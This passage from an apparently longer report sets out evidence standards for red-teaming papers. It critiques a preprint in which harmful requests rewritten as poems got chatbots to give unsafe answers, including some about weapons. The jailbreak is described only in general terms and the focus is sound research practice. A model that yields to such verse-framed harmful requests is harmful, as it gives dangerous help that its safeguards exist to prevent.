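Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on payment by result doesn't solve this, because an auditor may still fear losing future work. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other fields become concerned at 10% or 15%, though the limit may have to be higher in AI because there are so few clients. They recommend public registers of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as the United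 States has for the auditors of public companies.

A more thorough answer is to change who pays the evaluator. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the audited company at AAL-3 and above, but they don't recommend a particular payment arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

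Small firms are unlikely to use any of these arrangements for a preprint soon. A simpler remedy is to limit the auditor's discretion. If the firm first commits to all 500 records and a public lottery then selects the 60 that the auditor reads, a friendly auditor can be lenient only about the labels. Having two auditors work separately would make such leniency harder too.

Testing firms could also have their results checked by developers whose models did badly. These developers have good reason to look for mistakes, and the firms wouldn't need to pay them. DEXAI labelled all 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro unsafe. If Google examined those answers and couldn't fault the labels, that would be more convincing than approval from a company DEXAI pays. If Google disputed the labels, a third party would have to read the answers, because Google also has an interest in the result.

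## What reviewers should require

Testing firms can let outsiders check private results in several ways, but they have little reason to bother unless somebody insists. A referee can insist by holding up a paper, and a buyer by making the missing details a condition of the contract. A journalist can leave an unsupported percentage out of a story, and a regulator can decline to rely on it. All of them can follow the same steps:

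1. List the paper's claims, starting with the title and abstract, which other people are most likely to repeat.
2. Sort the claims by kind: existence, frequency, comparison, cause or compliance.
3. Compare what the authors have published with the minimum for that kind of claim.
4. Ask the authors for whatever is missing, and set a date.
5. If it doesn't arrive, weaken the wording or leave the claim out.

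### The minimum for each kind of claim

| Claim | Must be public | May be shown to reviewers only | Weaker wording if the authors supply neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the attack can work | Model version and test date; the kind of harm; a redacted example; how the model answered the same request in plain words | The full prompt and answer; for technical harms, a specialist's opinion of the answer | "The firm reports that it has found an attack" |
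| Frequency: how often it works | How many prompts the authors wrote, tried and kept; attempts per prompt; answers scored and excluded; judge instructions and error counts; one row per answer, without the text | The prompts and answers, or a random sample that the reviewer draws | "Some of the firm's prompts worked", with no percentage |
| Comparison: which model or attack does better | The same details for each side, with the same prompts, settings and judge; a margin of error for the difference | The prompts and answers for each side | "Results differed between models", with no ranking |
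| Cause: why it works | What differs between the two versions of each prompt; results and judge errors for both versions | The paired prompts and the rewriting instructions | "The rewritten prompts drew more unsafe answers", without "because" or "alone" |
| Compliance: whether a model meets a legal standard | The legal provision, the passing score and the reason for choosing that score | The developer's procedures and records | The test result, with no verdict on the law |

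Letting someone read material privately supports a claim only if that person is free to report what they found. If the firm publishes everything in the "must be public" column but no outsider has read the answers, a journalist can still quote the percentage, attributed to the firm as its own count.

### Details that every paper should give

Reviewers should require the exact version of the model, which authors very often leave out. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two members of a team of 15 read each paper and looked for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into a model's training or the use of unvalidated labels from a language model. Every paper had at least one, and their authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the team found. In 53 papers (73.6%),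 readers couldn't tell exactly which model the researchers had used, and none of those papers acknowledged the problem.

Evertz and colleagues then measured how much a model's version can affect results. They ran the same 16 kinds of attack on two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. Downloadable models also come in compressed copies that need less memory. Attacks on one CodeLlama model succeeded 18% of the time without compression and 70% with the heaviest compression. Models used as judges also vary by version. One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts in a test set, and another caught 41%. These are old models, and the attacks tried to extract a secret code rather than harmful instructions, so the effect may be smaller or larger in other studies.

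All 72 papers had passed peer review, so a referee's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checked these details. Evertz and colleagues made an error themselves, reporting eight of the 72 papers as 15.3% when the correct share is 11.1%. They published their data and code, so readers can check the rest of their work.

In DEXAI's poetry paper, only two of the 25 model names include a date. Bisconti and colleagues don't report when they ran the tests, or whether the downloadable models were compressed copies. They write that they used each provider's default safety settings and fixed sampling parameters, but providers change their defaults, so readers can't easily tell which safety settings were used without a test date.

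Authors can report exclusions in very little space. Maple and colleagues built twelve attacks for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark but give results for eleven, explaining that a limitation of their evaluator made them leave one out. Authors should also report the prompts they excluded, including any they tried informally before the study began. They should state how many prompts they wrote, how many they tried and on which models, and what rule they used to choose among them.

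Reviewers should require the paper to report the judge's version number, its full instructions, and a table of its errors for each type of prompt in the study. The paper should also include a statement of interests covering what the firm sells, who paid for the work, and whether any developer in the study, or any competitor of those developers, is a client of the firm or an investor in it.

Authors should also report which developers they notified, on what date, and what each developer replied. Notifying developers protects users, and reporting these details helps explain why a later attempt to repeat the test might fail, since the developer may have blocked the prompts by then.

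A firm that offers access to private material should name the person or organisation that decides on requests, the criteria for granting them, and a deadline for replying. A month seems reasonable for a small firm.

Most of this fits into one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> We sell red-teaming services. No developer paid for this study, and none whose models we tested is a client. We wrote 46 poems, tried them on two models and kept the 20 that worked best. From 3 to 7 November we sent each poem once to 25 models; Appendix A lists versions and settings. Twelve requests failed, so we scored 488 answers. We sent the poems to all nine developers on 10 November, and two replied. Researchers at universities and public bodies can apply for access to the data through our partner university, which decides within 30 days.

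A journalist who read this paragraph would know that the success rate describes the best 20 poems out of 46, and it contains nothing that would help an attacker.

### What conferences already ask for

Some of these requirements are already normal at academic conferences, but they don't bind a firm that posts a preprint and never submits it. USENIX, which runs a leading security symposium, requires an "Open Science" appendix in every paper submitted for 2027. In it, authors list the code, data and other material behind their results, explain how reviewers can get it, and justify anything they withhold. ACM CCS, another large security conference, has the same requirement for 2026, according to its *Call for Papers*. IEEE S&P and NDSS, the conference linked to the *Chasing Shadows* study, strongly encourage authors to share material but don't require it.

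NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a stricter rule on data. In its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets, reviewers must be able to open a new dataset without personally asking the lead researcher for access. DEXAI's offer in the stories paper would not meet that standard because it leaves access to the lab's discretion.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a separate standard for the reports AI developers publish with new models. It lists 28 things to report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

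| Rules | Exemption for dangerous material | Exemption for proprietary or confidential material |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Authors may keep it from the public but should show it to reviewers if at all possible | Authors may withhold it from reviewers too if a contract or the law requires this, and must explain |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Authors must justify withholding it, and should offer a partial, synthetic or redacted version if they can | The same; licensing restrictions can be a valid reason |
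| NDSS and IEEE S&P 2027 | None needed, because sharing is voluntary | None needed |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets | In rare cases, access through an established vetting process | None stated for datasets; some authors may justify withholding code |
| STREAM | Authors may omit it if an independent body has seen it and provides an attestation | The same |

USENIX has the strongest rules. Under its 2026 instructions, if reviewers disagree with a reason for withholding material, the authors must submit it or the paper will be rejected. Authors may restrict access to sensitive files but must publish the rest, and those who also restrict harmless files lose their place in the proceedings. Under that rule, DEXAI could have kept its poems private but would have had to release its labels. USENIX also wants files to stay available, so it does not accept GitHub, where DEXAI's later benchmark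 is stored, as a permanent home for material.

ACM CCS also says reviewers may reject a paper if a central claim depends on material that is missing without a convincing reason. NeurIPS is more lenient. It requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and other matters, but tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. A testing firm could truthfully answer "no" on data and still have its paper accepted if reviewers approved of the rest.

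Reviewers at the security conferences don't know who wrote a paper. This protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also hides what the authors' employer sells. USENIX asks authors to disclose funding and other interests in the final version, after reviewers have made their decision. To inform reviewers earlier, conferences could ask for an anonymous declaration with the submission, such as "Some authors work for a company that sells the kind of test reported here".

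In their calls for papers, the security conferences also don't specifically ask authors to report how many prompts they tried and discarded. USENIX has stopped accepting replication papers for 2027, so researchers who repeat a firm's study have one less place to publish the result.

Showing material to reviewers carries some risk. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that on 16 January 2026 an attacker downloaded papers and attachments for about 500 ACM CCS submissions from the conference's submission site. A firm can reasonably refuse to upload an answer containing a working recipe for a nerve agent to such a site. It could instead let a referee read that answer on a supervised computer, and it could still upload the labels and the ordinary fraud prompts.

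### What a badge proves

Many conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) award badges to papers whose supporting material passes an inspection. ACM CAIS's *Call for Artifacts* lists three: "Available", "Functional" and "Results Reproduced". Inspection is optional and takes place after the conference has accepted the paper, so a firm with something to hide can choose not to apply. USENIX, which uses similar badges, lets authors apply for the second and third without making proprietary files public, so keeping data private doesn't have to rule out a badge.

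The third badge may show only that the calculation works, not that the finding is true. If DEXAI supplied its 500 labels and a short script, an inspector could run the script, get 62% and award the badge without reading any of the models' answers. Readers of a red-teaming paper should ask whether the inspectors sent the prompts to the models again, labelled the answers again, or only recalculated the percentages.

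### What STREAM adds

STREAM's 28 criteria come closer to what a red-teaming paper needs. They cover the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items, how the automated judge worked and whether anyone compared its ratings with human ratings, the uncertainty in the results, and what evidence would have changed the paper's conclusion. Authors who used only part of a longer test have to explain how they chose that part. That criterion would apply to DEXAI's "Top 20" poems if the lab selected them from a larger set.

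McCaslin and colleagues also require the information to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble it from other documents. Reports must include at least one test question with an answer, but the dangerous parts can be blacked out. The example in *STREAM* hides the pathogen, the genetic change and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but still shows how difficult the question is. It also gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile, so readers know it is typical. DEXAI's cake poem shows the form of an attack, but readers can't tell from it how harmful or how well disguised the real attacks were.

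The attestation rule is the most useful part for firms with dangerous material. It lets a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if the developer confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the party vouches for it in the report. This is stricter than offering to answer requests, because an outsider must have examined the detail before publication.

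STREAM has limits as a model. McCaslin and colleagues designed the first version for chemical and biological benchmarks and warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed study can score full marks. None of its criteria covers funding or what the evaluator sells, an omission that matters much more for a testing firm than for a developer reporting on its own product. On the summary checklist, a report need only say whether its authors compared the judge with people. DEXAI's "strong agreement" would satisfy that item, so reviewers should ask for the counts as well.

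### A verdict on the poetry paper

The procedure leads to very different verdicts on different claims in DEXAI's November 2025 preprint.

| Claim | Verdict | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Verse can get chatbots to go along with harmful requests | Accept | The claim as it stands |
| Models gave usable help with weapons | Unconfirmed | The judges labelled some answers about weapons unsafe |
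| The attack is "universal" | Reject | Verse raised the average unsafe rate for all nine developers, but not for every model |
| 62% of answers to the handwritten poems were unsafe | Attribute to the lab | Many of the lab's 20 poems worked on many of the models |
| Verse raised the unsafe rate from 8.08% to 43.07% | Accept the direction; attribute the size to the lab | Turning requests into verse made unsafe answers much more common |
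| The effect covers many types of harm | Accept provisionally | The unsafe rate rose by at least 24 points in all 12 categories, by the lab's count |
| Some models resist verse far better than others | Accept provisionally for large gaps | GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on these prompts; close rankings mean little |
| Smaller models "consistently" resist better | Reject | True of the GPT-5 models but not of GPT-OSS |
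| Style "alone" is enough | Not supported | Rewriting changed the vocabulary and length as well as the style |
| Verse has a larger effect than MLCommons' jailbreaks | Not supported | The two studies used different models and judges |
| The rates are probably a lower bound | Not supported | The lab has not published how often its judges were wrong |
| Fixed benchmarks may overstate how safe a model is | Accept | Regulators should include reworded prompts in their tests |

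Reviewers should be more willing to accept the 43% than the 62%. The labels are missing for both, but the 43% comes from the larger experiment, which compared verse with plain language and found a wide gap. The judges might have been much less accurate on answers to verse than on answers to prose, so the figure should be reported without decimals, but this isn't likely enough to justify rejecting the finding.

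Two statements about the size of the effect don't match the paper's own tables. The authors write "up to 18 times" in the abstract, but that figure fits only one model. In the introduction, where they compare developers, they write "up to three times", which is too low because the average rate for Qwen's models rose almost tenfold.

The other error is in a paragraph addressed to regulators, where Bisconti and colleagues write that a minimal change of style "can reduce refusal rates by an order of magnitude", or tenfold. Across all models, the share of safe answers fell from 92% to 57%. Even the largest fall, for DeepSeek's chat model, was about fourfold, from 91% to 23%. Bisconti and colleagues may have meant the rate of *unsafe* answers, which rose more than tenfold for two of the 25 models. A regulator who quoted the sentence would badly underestimate how much protection was left.

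On this evidence, a referee could fairly recommend publishing the paper after a major revision. The revision would make the larger experiment the main result, and would remove the 62% figure from the abstract unless the lab supplied the number of poems it wrote, the 500 labels and a sample of answers. If the reviewers agreed with the labels, the abstract could report the 62% as a description of how those 20 poems performed.

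### Whether the demands shut out small firms

A company with five employees can't document its work as thoroughly as Google can, so strict rules might leave public red-teaming to the richest organisations. This is a serious worry because small independent firms can publish findings that developers dislike.

The firm must already know most of what is on this list. It needed a denominator to calculate each percentage it reports, and its staff know what it sells. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their own checklist and found that many took only a few sentences. DEXAI has already paid for the human labels, which are the expensive part of validating a judge.

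Reviewers should also require more evidence for stronger claims. A small firm that reports one working attack needs a model version, a date, a redacted example and someone to confirm the answer. It needs hundreds of labels only if it reports a percentage, and paired prompts only if it tries to explain the cause.

Vetting people who ask for dangerous files is a burden, so the objection has more weight here. Repositories such as Zenodo, which USENIX recommends, can store the files permanently and restrict who opens them, but somebody still has to read the applications. A firm with a university partner, such as DEXAI, could ask the university to do this. A firm without one could show its material to a conference's reviewers or to one outside specialist, and report that nobody else has seen it.

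Low standards also hurt small groups. Hussain decided to criticise 1Password's paper publicly after seeing it draw attention away from more rigorous work by groups with fewer resources. Careful researchers without a publicity department can't easily compete with a company that gets the same press coverage with less evidence.

### Publishing a warning without the percentage

The second objection is that rejecting such papers could suppress warnings about real dangers. If a firm has found a way to get weapons advice from a popular chatbot, users and developers need to know, even if the firm kept poor records. A referee who delays the paper for six months to get confusion matrices may do more harm than one who accepts a sloppy paper.

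This is a good reason to publish the warning, but not the percentage. As Hussain points out, demonstrating a vulnerability takes less evidence than making a scientific claim from an empirical study, and a blog post can present observations without claiming scientific authority. Software companies routinely issue security advisories on this basis. An advisory identifies the flawed product and what to do about the flaw, and usually doesn't need to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

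DEXAI could have written in November 2025: "Models from all nine developers we tested went along with at least one harmful request when we wrote it as a poem." That claim is alarming enough to get a developer's attention, and it depends much less on the judges' accuracy than the 62% figure does. The judges labelled at least 16 answers from each developer's models unsafe, and the claim is true if just one of those labels per developer is right. Someone at DEXAI could have confirmed it by carefully reading nine answers, one from each developer's models.

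Such a warning should name the model versions and the test dates, describe the technique in general terms, and include a redacted example. It should state what the firm sells and when it notified the developers. It should also give a date by which the firm will either publish its counts or announce that it won't, so that the firm can't indefinitely use the warning to advertise findings nobody can check. If the danger is severe, the firm should send the full prompt to the developer and a government AI institute before publishing anything.

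A conference may be the wrong place for this kind of publication. Papers that present collections of examples or trial-and-error probes are out of scope for the machine-learning security track at ACM CCS. A firm could publish faster on its own website or in a joint notice with a developer that has confirmed the flaw.

Leaving out the percentage deprives buyers of some useful information. A bank deciding whether to delay its chatbot will treat an attack that works half the time differently from one that works once in a thousand attempts. But a percentage from unknown prompts on somebody else's system would be a poor guide to the bank's own risk. The bank could learn more by having 100 ordinary requests rewritten as verse and testing its own chatbot with both versions.

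Removing percentages won't prevent every misleading headline, since WIRED's misleading headline about poems and nuclear weapons contained no number. Until a specialist has confirmed that the model's answers would work, the firm should say in its warning only that the model agreed to help.
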